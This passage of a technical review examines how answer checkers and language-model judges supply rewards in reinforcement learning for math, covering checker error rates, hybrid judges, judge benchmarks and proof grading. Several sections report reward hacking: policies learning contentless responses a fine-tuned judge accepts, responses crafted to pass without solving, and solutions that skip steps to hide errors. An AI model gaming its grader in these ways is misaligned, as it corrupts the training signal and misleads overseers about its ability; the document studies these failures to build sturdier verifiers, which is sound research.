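The string normalizer returns a verdict on every rewrite but wrongly rejects 4.8%. The cascade accepts every rewrite it can judge but crashes on the other 3,967. More than half of those are unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3, and it also fails on every set. A better parser could therefore recover all of these inputs, while a better equality test would recover none. When both checkers return a verdict, they disagree in only 0.4% of cases.

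The results depend on the inputs. Without the generated references, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, a spread of 31 points rather than 41. Xin reports that the checkers' ranking stays the same, but the cascade actually moves slightly ahead of the string normalizer. The rewrites also don't occur in the proportions a model would produce, and deciding which forms are within a checker's scope takes judgment. Xin did no training runs, so the audit can't show how much these rejections would change a policy.

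### A tolerance that grows with the answer

The audit also found a false positive with an exact threshold. When the cascade compares a response $a$ with a reference $b$ as numbers, it allows a relative difference of up to $10^{-4}$:

$$|a-b| \le 10^{-4}\,|b|$$

If the reference is 1,000, the allowance is 0.1, so the cascade rejects 1,001. If the reference is 10,000, the allowance is 1, so it accepts 10,001. In general, the cascade accepts an answer that is off by one when the reference $b$ satisfies $|b| \ge 10{,}000$.

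Xin's measurements match the formula. The cascade accepted none of the 1,081 off-by-one answers for references below 10,000 and all 206 for references of 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. The cascade's overall false-positive rate on these answers was 16.0%, but that average doesn't show the threshold. AIME answers never exceed 999, so an audit that used only AIME problems would find no accepted off-by-one answers.

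The allowance grows with the reference answer. For the integer answer 200,293,447 in the game of moves on nine cells, the cascade would accept any number within about 20,029 of the right value, so a policy could earn full reward with a good estimate. Checkers need some tolerance for rounded decimals, such as 0.333333 for 1/3, but they could apply it only when the reference or the response is a decimal, and compare integers exactly.

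### Correct answers among a model's rejections

For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, answer each Big-Math problem four times. They scored the responses with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, and kept the 226,000 that contained a boxed answer but that the checker had rejected. They counted a rejection as a false negative if two language models both judged the answer correct.

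By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were correct. They came from 40,000 problems, and the share was highest for Chinese school exams, at over 50%. The team reviewed 200 of the supposed false negatives by hand and found one mistake. That check supports the cases the two models agreed on, but it can't measure how many correct answers the models missed.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the reference or the response. In one case, the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as $k<-5$ for the interval $(-\infty,-5)$. Math-Verify deliberately rejects mismatches like this last example, so whether they count as errors depends on what the checker's designers want to prevent.

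Some of the other cases are also debatable. The list of false-negative types includes an answer of 1.3% where the reference is 1.27%, which many teachers would mark wrong. In another example, the reference is 6.46 days and the model's answer is 84/13, which is 6.4615 and more exact. The relative difference is about 0.00024, which is outside even the cascade's tolerance. Loosening the tolerance enough to accept this answer would also make the cascade accept off-by-one answers from about 4,200 upward, instead of from 10,000.

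### Why the two audits don't measure the same thing

It is tempting to read 38.5% as the checker's false-negative rate. It is the share of rejected responses that are correct, whereas the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects. The two can be very different. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, and the checker has false-negative rate $\rho^-$ and false-positive rate $\rho^+$, the share of rejections that are correct is

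$$\frac{p\,\rho^-}{p\,\rho^- + (1-p)(1-\rho^+)}$$

When a model is stronger, a larger share of the answers a checker rejects are actually correct, because the model gives fewer wrong answers. For example, a checker might reject 14% of correct answers and never accept a wrong one. If the model is right 30% of the time, about 6% of the rejected answers are correct. If the model is right 82% of the time, about 39% are.

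The published counts allow a rough estimate of the actual false-negative rate. Four responses to each of about 251,000 problems make roughly a million responses, and Prime Verifier can have accepted at most 778,000 of them. Adding the 87,000 correct responses it rejected gives at most 865,000 identified correct responses, so it rejected at least about 10% of them. The true rate is higher if many responses had no boxed answer. It is probably well below 38.5% and nearer to the 14% implied by Huang and colleagues' average recall for rule-based checkers.

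Xin's audit measures a false-negative rate on a chosen list of rewrites, not on a model's own answers. The paper compares its results with reported false-negative rates "near 38%" on real outputs and calls its own measurement a lower bound on them. The 38% appears to be the share-of-rejections figure from *TinyV*, although Xin credits it to another paper. The rewrites don't provide a lower bound, because a model that never wrote such forms would have no answers rejected for using them, even though Math-Verify's plain setting rejected 46% of the rewrites in its scope. The difference between the two rates matters because some methods for correcting the training gradient take the false-negative rate as an input.

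*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measured recall on real responses, though for unusually awkward problems. It used HardVerify-Math, a benchmark of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues assembled because each had produced at least one false negative. Three models answered every problem, giving 750 responses.

A simple checker from the training library verl recognized only 10.1% of the correct answers. Math-Verify recognized 38.6% when Tao and colleagues called it directly, and 68.4% through verl's own wrapper. False-positive rates were between 0 and 1.6%. Because of the selection, these recall figures are far lower than they would be on ordinary problems, but they confirm on real responses that the same library can produce very different results depending on the code around it. Tao and colleagues found that Math-Verify, when called directly, had trouble with answers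 that differed only in being a list or a set.

### A small model for the rejected answers

To recover some of the correct answers that were rejected, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, also called TinyV, to recognize these false negatives. It takes the question, the reference and the extracted answer as input and outputs "True" or "False". Its 159,000 training examples came from the audit and from variations written by a larger model. During reinforcement learning, TinyV runs only after Prime Verifier has rejected an answer, and this added about 6% overhead. A version that reasoned before giving its output performed about as well, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

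A second checker that reviews only the answers a rule-based checker rejects can turn rejections into acceptances but never the reverse, so false negatives can only fall and false positives can only rise. In a hypothetical case, the rule-based checker rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones. If a small model then accepts 80% of the wrongly rejected answers and 5% of the rightly rejected ones, the combined false-negative rate falls to 2.8%, while the false-positive rate rises to about 6%.

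The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 Big-Math problems, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules alone | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad problems | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
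| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Nearly all of the general model's average gain comes from HardVerify-Math. The other changes are small, and two of them are losses. The AMC percentages fit a test of 83 problems, so the general model's loss there is a single problem. The training problems had also produced false negatives in the audit, so TinyV had more to correct than it would in a typical dataset. The result is good evidence that accepting correct answers the rule-based checker rejected helps on problems whose answers are hard to compare, but weak evidence that it improves mathematical performance in general.

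The gain may come from more groups carrying a gradient. In a separate analysis of training with Prime Verifier alone, the checker marked every rollout wrong for about 50% of the problems early in the run, while the language-model reviewers did so for only 35%. In the other roughly 15% of problems, the policy had written at least one correct answer that the checker rejected, so GRPO got no gradient from those problems.

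Xu and colleagues also trained both models on 5,000 DeepScaleR problems with easily checked answers, such as plain numbers. These models scored only 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, below even the models trained on Big-Math with the rule-based checker alone. The team suggests that training on simple answers leaves a model unprepared for problems with complicated ones. If so, choosing problems to suit a weak checker harms training in a way that the checker's error rates don't measure. But the two training sets also differ in source and difficulty, and half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer form.

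## Language models as judges of final answers

A model judge usually grades a final answer by reading the question, the reference and the response, then returning a verdict such as YES or NO. Its instructions are written in ordinary prose. For science olympiad problems, *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses a prompt with instructions to accept equivalent algebraic expressions, other names for the same compound and numbers that agree after rounding, so that 6.69 matches 6.7. A rule-based checker would need separate code for each of these kinds of match.

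A judge can also recognize equivalences that nobody listed. Huang and colleagues give the example of a question about the number of points where a polygon's diagonals cross. The reference was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose 4 things from $n$, and the response was $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. The two are equal, but the rules rejected the response. They also rejected 45° for $\pi/4$, which match only because the question is about an angle. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based checker that rejected an infinite product because its index was $m$ instead of $n$.

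However, a language model judge has no fixed definition of equality. When Aggarwal and colleagues had the open model GPT-OSS-120B compare eight answers to one problem in pairs, it sometimes matched answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. A judge's verdict can also depend on how a response is written rather than on its answer. Some judges accept responses that contain no answer, and a policy can learn to write such responses.

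Using a judge doesn't fix a bad answer key either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompt the judge in *CompassVerifier* to treat the reference as always correct and to ignore any errors in the reasoning.

A generative judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while a discriminative judge outputs only the verdict. Generative judges can work through a conversion or an algebraic step, but they take longer, and their written reasoning can lead them to the wrong verdict.

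### What a judge adds to the rules

To measure both kinds of checker, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four math training sets and collected two responses to each. GPT-4o, whose labels agreed with human ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, labeled all 8,000. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

They then tested three rule-based checkers on responses from one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and added a general science set. The table shows their recall:

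| Dataset | verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

The 86% average recall that Huang and colleagues report for rule-based checkers covers only verl's checker on the four math sets. That checker mostly compares strings and misses about one correct answer in seven. The other two checkers parse LaTeX and average 92% and 93%, so they miss about one in 13. Precision was at least 98% even on science.

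Recall also fell as the responding model got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on the two long-reasoning models and was higher on weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only strong models solve and whose answers are harder to compare. The false-negative rate therefore rises as the policy improves, in addition to the growing share of correct answers among the rejections.

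Huang and colleagues' remedy is a hybrid that, like TinyV, sends the judge only the responses that the rules reject. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with no special training for the task. Alone, it recognized only 77% of the correct answers on DeepScaleR, far fewer than Math-Verify, because small reasoning models can overthink an easy comparison. Used after Math-Verify, it raised recall from 94% to 97%. Huang and colleagues say that the hybrid keeps precision above 98%, but by their own figures precision on Skywork-OR1 fell from 98.8% to 95.4%.

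They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with each system. The average over six math benchmarks was 55.0% with Math-Verify alone and 57.3% with the hybrid, but training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. The largest improvement was on AIME 2024, from 15.3% to 20.4%. AIME answers are integers, which any rule-based checker can compare, so the policy seems to have learned more than how to handle awkward notation. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 5.1-point gain is about one and a half problems. The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run.

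### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the small judge. They had it write several judgments of responses to about 1,000 problems, kept the roughly 20,000 that agreed with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned it on those judgments. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

The next table compares it with judges that showed no sign of being exploited in training. The comparison judge was the original small judge on DeepScaleR and general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge from another research group, on the other two sets. All judges ran after Math-Verify.

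| Training set | Before training | Rules alone | Hybrid, unexploited judge | Hybrid, fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0% | 55.0% | 57.3% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

The first two rows are averages over the six math benchmarks. The third is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training with the fine-tuned judge slightly lowered the model's accuracy on this set.

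In the DeepScaleR run, the reward jumped after about 450 steps, but GPT-4o's scores of the same policy's responses did not rise and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce responses that the judge accepted even though they had no mathematical content. The same divergence appeared after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on the science set. Testing the judge on a fixed set of answers couldn't have predicted this, because those answers came from models that had never trained against it.

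Huang and colleagues tested judges on 471 problems, using 13 kinds of response designed to be accepted without solving the problem. Generative judges accepted up to 77.9% of the responses of one kind. Larger judges tended to accept fewer, but not always. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% on average, while the math-specialized model of the same size accepted 12.0%.

The discriminative judges did far better. Two versions of xVerify, a fine-tuned judge, accepted at most about 1% on the main kinds. In a training run with the larger version, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge is harder to steer if it writes no reasoning, and they recommend discriminative judges for training.

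That advice is based on one family of judges, whose training data also differed from that of the others. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed with a judge that gave binary verdicts. Leaving out the reasoning is probably not enough protection on its own.

A training run in which the policy doesn't exploit the judge is also weak evidence that the judge is safe. The original small judge accepted more than 20% of several kinds of empty response in the direct test, yet the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find it. If so, the same judge could fail with a stronger policy.

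### Answers that judges get wrong

Two benchmarks show which answers are hardest for judges. Liu and colleagues built VerifierBench from more than 1.3 million responses by over 50 models. They discarded responses on which three smaller judges agreed, then those on which a stronger judge gave the same verdict under several prompts. After further cleaning, people labeled the roughly 5,000 that remained. The benchmark contains 2,817 of these: 1,092 correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid (cut off, repetitive or otherwise impossible to grade). The low scores below therefore come from disputed cases, not typical responses.

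| Answer type | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 F1 | CompassVerifier-32B accuracy | CompassVerifier-32B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 89.4% | 91.0% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Yes or no | 80.4% | 80.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Short text | 83.1% | 64.7% | 88.4% | 79.8% |
| Several parts | 68.3% | 44.7% | 93.6% | 89.2% |
| Sequence | 88.3% | 43.3% | 93.2% | 74.6% |
| Number | 64.1% | 31.6% | 80.9% | 74.7% |
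| Formula | 68.6% | 22.9% | 79.9% | 71.4% |

F1 combines precision and recall and gives no credit for rejecting wrong answers. Judges have high accuracy but low F1 on sequences, probably because few of those responses are correct. One item asks for 17 words in alphabetical order, and a judge has to notice that the response swaps "ocean" and "octennial". Judges do poorly on both measures for formulas and numbers, even CompassVerifier, which Liu and colleagues trained for this task.

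Some errors occur because judges ignore what the question asks for. Like symbolic checkers, judges tend to accept an equivalent but unsimplified expression when the problem asks for a simplified one. They may also accept a multiple-choice response with the right letter but the wrong text beside it. Liu and colleagues found that most disputed responses were incorrect, and take this as a sign that judges accept too much. It could also mean that models often get hard questions wrong.

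CompassVerifier's lead on VerifierBench may overstate its advantage. Its training data came from the same pipeline as the benchmark, and every judge had to answer immediately, which handicaps general models that do better with reasoning. The gap was also smaller when the judges supplied rewards for training. CompassVerifier-32B has an average F1 score of 87.7% on the benchmark, compared with 42.2% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, but a 4-billion-parameter model reached 21.2% on AIME 2024 after training with the former and 19.6% with the latter. Training with Math-Verify gave only 8.9%.

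In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge should see the whole response or only the boxed answer. They collected 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, had the reasoning model QwQ-32B answer them, and labeled the answers by hand. Each judge saw either the whole response or the boxed answer, with an output limit of either 8 or 4,000 tokens.

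Showing the whole response to the best specialized judge, a 9-billion-parameter xVerify model, raised its accuracy from 89.1% to 91.0% under the short limit. This is a small gain for processing an average of 4,553 tokens. The extra text can also mislead the judge, since a response can derive the right result and then box the wrong one, which Li and colleagues count as an error.

The output limit mattered more. With a limit of 8 tokens, several generative judges, including all the Qwen3 models, returned no valid verdict because they were still writing their reasoning. With the longer limit, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in mathematics stayed at 78% but its recall fell from 92% to 48%, so it must also have accepted fewer wrong answers.

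Specialized judges were the stricter group. In mathematics, the xVerify models recognized only 54 to 65% of correct answers even with the whole response in view, compared with at least 94% in chemistry. (The recall figures for the smallest and largest models swap places between two of the result tables, so the range is safer than any single value.)

Yan and colleagues built a different benchmark, also called VerifyBench. Its hard subset consists of cases on which strong models disagreed, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). Liu and colleagues compared prompts on this subset. Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.5% with their prompt and 63.0% with the benchmark's own, so a judge's accuracy depends on the prompt as well as the model.

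### When to use rules and when to use a judge

The case for rule-based checkers is strongest when answers are short and conventional. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for both kinds of checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. $J$, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, was 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge. The policy being trained could exploit the judge's false positives.

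Rule-based checkers do much worse when the answer is a matrix, a set or a piecewise function. Aggarwal and colleagues collected cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about such answers and had human annotators judge them. Of the 168 cases on which the annotators agreed, o3 was right in 94% and Math-Verify in 6%. The sample contains only disagreements, so these figures don't show how often either checker is wrong overall.

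Math-Verify accepted 88 of the 93 answers that people judged not equivalent, a count calculated from the published scores. Rules can therefore wrongly accept complicated answers, and a hybrid wouldn't catch these errors because its judge doesn't check answers that the rules accept. General models handled these cases well. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people 95.2% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B agreed 92.3% of the time. CompassVerifier-32B agreed 91.7% of the time, so its large lead on VerifierBench didn't carry over.

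Aggarwal and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with three verifiers on two datasets. DeepScaleR has mostly simple answers, while their own Principia Collection has only complicated ones. The model averaged 13.31% across the test benchmarks before training.

| Verifier | After training on DeepScaleR | After training on Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.67% | 16.30% |
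| general-verifier | 29.93% | 9.54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45% | 31.80% |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for simple answers, but for complicated ones GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, did much better than the other verifiers. The weaker judge, general-verifier, did more harm than the rules. The two judges had nearly the same recall on the disputed cases (93% and 92%), but general-verifier accepted about 14 of the 93 wrong answers, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted only 2.

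Training with general-verifier on the Principia Collection also cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.5% to 0.42%. Scattered mistakes by the judge would be unlikely to cause such a large drop, so the policy may have exploited the judge. The same judge had worked well for Huang and colleagues, but they used it only on answers that Math-Verify had rejected, and those answers were usually simpler.

GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage in this comparison because it also wrote the problems and supplied the reference answers by majority vote. Some of its lead could come from matching its own answers, but not all of it, because accuracy also rose from 10.2% to 24.0% on AIME 2025, whose answers are independent of GPT-OSS-120B.

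Newer judges agree closely with people on ordinary answers. In *DocScope* (2026), every judge tested on 150 answers about long documents was more than 96% accurate, including Claude Opus 4.7 at 96.6%. Agreement still depends on the model. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa with human labels of 0.920 for Qwen 3.6 Plus but only 0.676 for the older Qwen3 235B. Both papers tested judges on fixed sets of answers, without training a policy on their verdicts.

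Accuracy on fixed answers is only a rough guide to a judge's value in training. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. In another study, xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify but added only 0.8 points when used as the source of reward. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the policy's current responses, which showed that the policy was exploiting their fine-tuned judge. Anyone training with a judge can run the same check, provided the second judge doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

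## Correct answers with faulty reasoning, and proofs written in prose

Even a perfect judge of final answers examines only the end of a response. Take a problem that asks how many regions a disc splits into when straight lines join every pair of five points on its edge, with no three lines crossing at one point inside. A model counts the regions for one, two, three and four points, gets 1, 2, 4 and 8, and assumes that the number keeps doubling. It answers 16, which is correct, and earns full reward. But the general count for $n$ points is

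$$\binom{n}{4}+\binom{n}{2}+1$$

For six points this gives 31, while doubling gives 32. If some of the other rollouts for the problem fail, GRPO raises the probability of the doubling step along with the rest of the response. A lucky guess would earn the same reward.

### Grading the reasoning along with the answer

How often such cases occur matters for a debate about what models learn from RLVR. Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ sampled responses has the right answer. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that models without RLVR catch up with their RLVR-trained versions when $K$ is large. They suggested that the training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

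Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of the untrained model's successes are guesses. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so even a program that picked at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if the final answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written before it) are both correct. If $D$ of $G$ responses meet both conditions, the estimate is

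$$1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

Pass@K uses the same formula with the number of right answers in place of $D$. If 4 of 16 responses have the right answer but only one of those has sound reasoning, Pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on the integer-answer set DAPO-Math-17k. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B judged each chain of thought several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up under Pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead at every $K$ up to 1,024 under CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems.

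The team manually inspected cases where the untrained model had a few right answers but the judge had rejected the reasoning behind every one. They agreed with the rejections, but this check doesn't measure how often the judge accepted flawed reasoning.

### Why rewarding answers can still favor valid reasoning

Wen and colleagues also explain mathematically why training on answers alone could improve reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of responses with correct reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that incorrect reasoning does. They assume that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. In a large group, the average reward is $p\alpha+(1-p)\beta$, so the average GRPO advantages are

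$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{s} \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{s}$$

for correct and incorrect reasoning respectively, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so the update makes correct reasoning more likely.

With $p=0.3$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, the average advantage is +1.00 for valid reasoning and −0.43 for invalid reasoning. But a flawed response that reaches the right answer has an advantage of +1.20, the same as a valid response with the right answer. Such flawed responses make up about a third of all right answers. Training therefore discourages invalid reasoning on average, because most of it leads to wrong answers, but still reinforces the invalid reasoning that leads to right ones. If every region-counting problem in the training set had five points or fewer, the doubling rule would always receive full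 reward. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a model starts with biases or false beliefs that lead to right answers.

The incentive to reason correctly also disappears as accuracy rises. When Wen and colleagues reran the DAPO training, the policy answered most of the training problems correctly almost every time after 400 steps, but for the median problem the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of those correct responses. A group in which every answer is right produces no gradient, so further training on those problems couldn't fix the remaining faulty reasoning.

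Some of the remaining flaws may have been minor. The team fine-tuned the original model on reasoning from different stages of the run. Reasoning from later stages produced better models, even when the judge had found errors in it.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar level of flawed reasoning with another judge, Qwen3-32B. In three models, 20 to 40% of rollouts with correct answers contained an invalid step. When the team trained one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share stayed near 30% as accuracy rose. Wen and colleagues had seen reasoning improve during training, but they used a larger model and a different judge, so it isn't clear which trend is typical.

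Treating solutions with the right answer but flawed reasoning as wrong improved the final AIME 2024 score, though progress was slower at first. Ding and colleagues therefore gave a fully correct solution a reward of 1, a flawed one with the right answer 0, and a wrong answer −1. A reward of 0 is above the group's average when wrong answers outnumber fully correct solutions, and below it when the reverse is true. Training thus encourages flawed solutions while the policy can't do better and discourages them later. This reward raised scores on AIME and GPQA-Diamond and reduced the share of flawed solutions, while adding less than 20% to training time.

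Ding and colleagues tried a more detailed reward, the proportion of steps before the first detected error. But the policy learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the others, so its solutions had fewer visible errors and larger gaps.

### Human grades for olympiad proofs

In early 2025, language models wrote poor proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports human grades for models' proofs on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), in which all six problems require a full argument. The best model averaged about 30% and most scored below 5%. Common failures included flawed logic and unjustified assumptions. A few months later, the public models in *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, scored below 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Open Proof Corpus, also from 2025, collected model-written proofs with human verdicts.

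Those scores are now out of date. In late 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, according to experts who graded its proofs. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at that year's IMO (The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*). Xiaohongshu said that the organizers had graded its model's solutions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MathArena team retired its competition benchmarks, including the proof-based ones, because models had saturated them and might have seen the problems in training.

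Human graders now also judge research mathematics, where correctness is harder to define. Nature describes the second round of First Proof, whose results came out in June 2026, as the first test to combine research-level problems, no overlap with training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The graders counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, a standard that journals call "accept with minor revisions". According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, some answers were so close to this threshold that the final scores were partly a matter of chance.

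### Grading a proof without an answer to match

A checker cannot judge a prose proof by comparing it with a stored proof, as it would compare a number with an answer key, because two valid proofs of the same theorem can use different lemmas, in a different order and in different detail. A marking scheme helps by listing the steps that earn points, but the grader must still decide whether an unfamiliar argument achieves the same thing as those steps.

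To test how well models grade proofs, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from correct solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems and planted errors that each corresponded to a deduction in the marking scheme. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs on the olympiad scale of 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

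Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. The experts scored 0.76. All the models scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. A few small models did worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow the reference solution. Several larger models graded too generously, and Gemini 3 Pro's majority grade over 16 attempts was about 1.4 points too high on average.

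In the team's MABGrader method, a model writes a case for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly scores how fair those cases are, scoring the promising ones more often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.46 to 0.63 but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 0.66. The method also requires a reference solution, which an open problem doesn't have.

Training often needs only a pass or fail, which is easier than assigning partial credit. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive open models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs that humans had already graded, counting 6 or 7 points as a pass. Each model saw a reference solution but no problem-specific marking scheme. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B matched the human decision 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, and cost about a hundredth as much.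 Failing every proof would have matched the human decision 71.5% of the time.

Combining the three verdicts means choosing between two kinds of error. The last two columns below follow from Grayzel's published figures for the full set.

| Rule for passing a proof | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three models pass it | 74.4% | 91.2% | 16% | 0.75 |
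| All three models pass it | 85.5% | 77.7% | 7% | 0.71 |

People had given a failing grade to about one in seven of the unanimously accepted proofs. If the error rates were the same but only 5% of all the proofs were valid, instead of the 34% in this set, 37% of the unanimously accepted proofs would be valid.

### Models trained to grade proofs

Human grading is too slow to supply all the labels for a training set. In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed about 90 hours to grade 864 proofs, using two undergraduates per proof and a third when those two disagreed. They therefore built most of their training set with models and used people to audit it.

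The team started with olympiad and undergraduate competition problems, official solutions and some student work, leaving out geometry. Four language models then wrote new proofs and modified existing ones. To label each proof as correct or incorrect, the team collected three verdicts from DeepSeek-R1 and one each from GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and kept the proof only if all five agreed.

The team next divided the proofs into groups by problem source, generation method and the model that wrote them. People checked samples from each group in three rounds, and the team dropped the whole group if agreement with the models' labels fell below 75% in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third. This produced 20,904 labeled proofs with less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours or more to grade every proof by hand.

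Requiring unanimity removes the disputed proofs, which a grader most needs to learn from. It also keeps any error that all the models miss, unless the audit finds it. The audit guaranteed at least 30 checks per group, and 27 agreements out of 30 are consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from roughly 73% to 98%.

Yang and colleagues used these labels to train ProofVerifier, a family of graders of several sizes. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, was 82.4% accurate on a held-out test set with human labels. They also compared the 8-billion-parameter version with OPC-R1-8B, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model on about 3,000 human-graded proofs from the Open Proof Corpus.

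| Grader | Yang and colleagues' test set | Open Proof Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.6% | 70.8% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| ProofVerifier-8B | 76.8% | 75.7% |

Each grader did best on proofs like those it had trained on, and OPC-R1-8B did worse than the starting model on the other set. Human labels evidently don't guarantee that a grader will work on other kinds of proofs. ProofVerifier-8B's accuracy also fell by almost 19 points, to 58.2%, when Yang and colleagues converted their test proofs to the style of a math forum. They emphasize that this still beats the starting model's 56.7%. A policy trained against this grader might gain reward by changing its style without improving its mathematics.

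Training a grader on verdicts also brings back the problem of right answers with bad reasoning. A grader that marks a proof incorrect for an invented reason earns full reward if the proof is in fact wrong. Yang and colleagues used a second model to screen out incoherent reasoning, but that model didn't check the mathematics. Ding and colleagues reduced their grader's reward according to how far the step it flagged was from the actual first error.

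DeepSeek's researchers trained a model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the errors that a grader reports exist. Experts first scored proofs as 0 (fundamentally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 1 (complete and rigorous), and the grader earned more reward for scores closer to the experts'. The team then multiplied this reward by the meta-verifier's rating of the grader's written critique. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without loss of scoring accuracy, although the ratings came from the same meta-verifier used to calculate the reward.

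The policy in DeepSeekMath-V2 had to write a proof and then grade it. If both parts followed the required format, its reward was

$$0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

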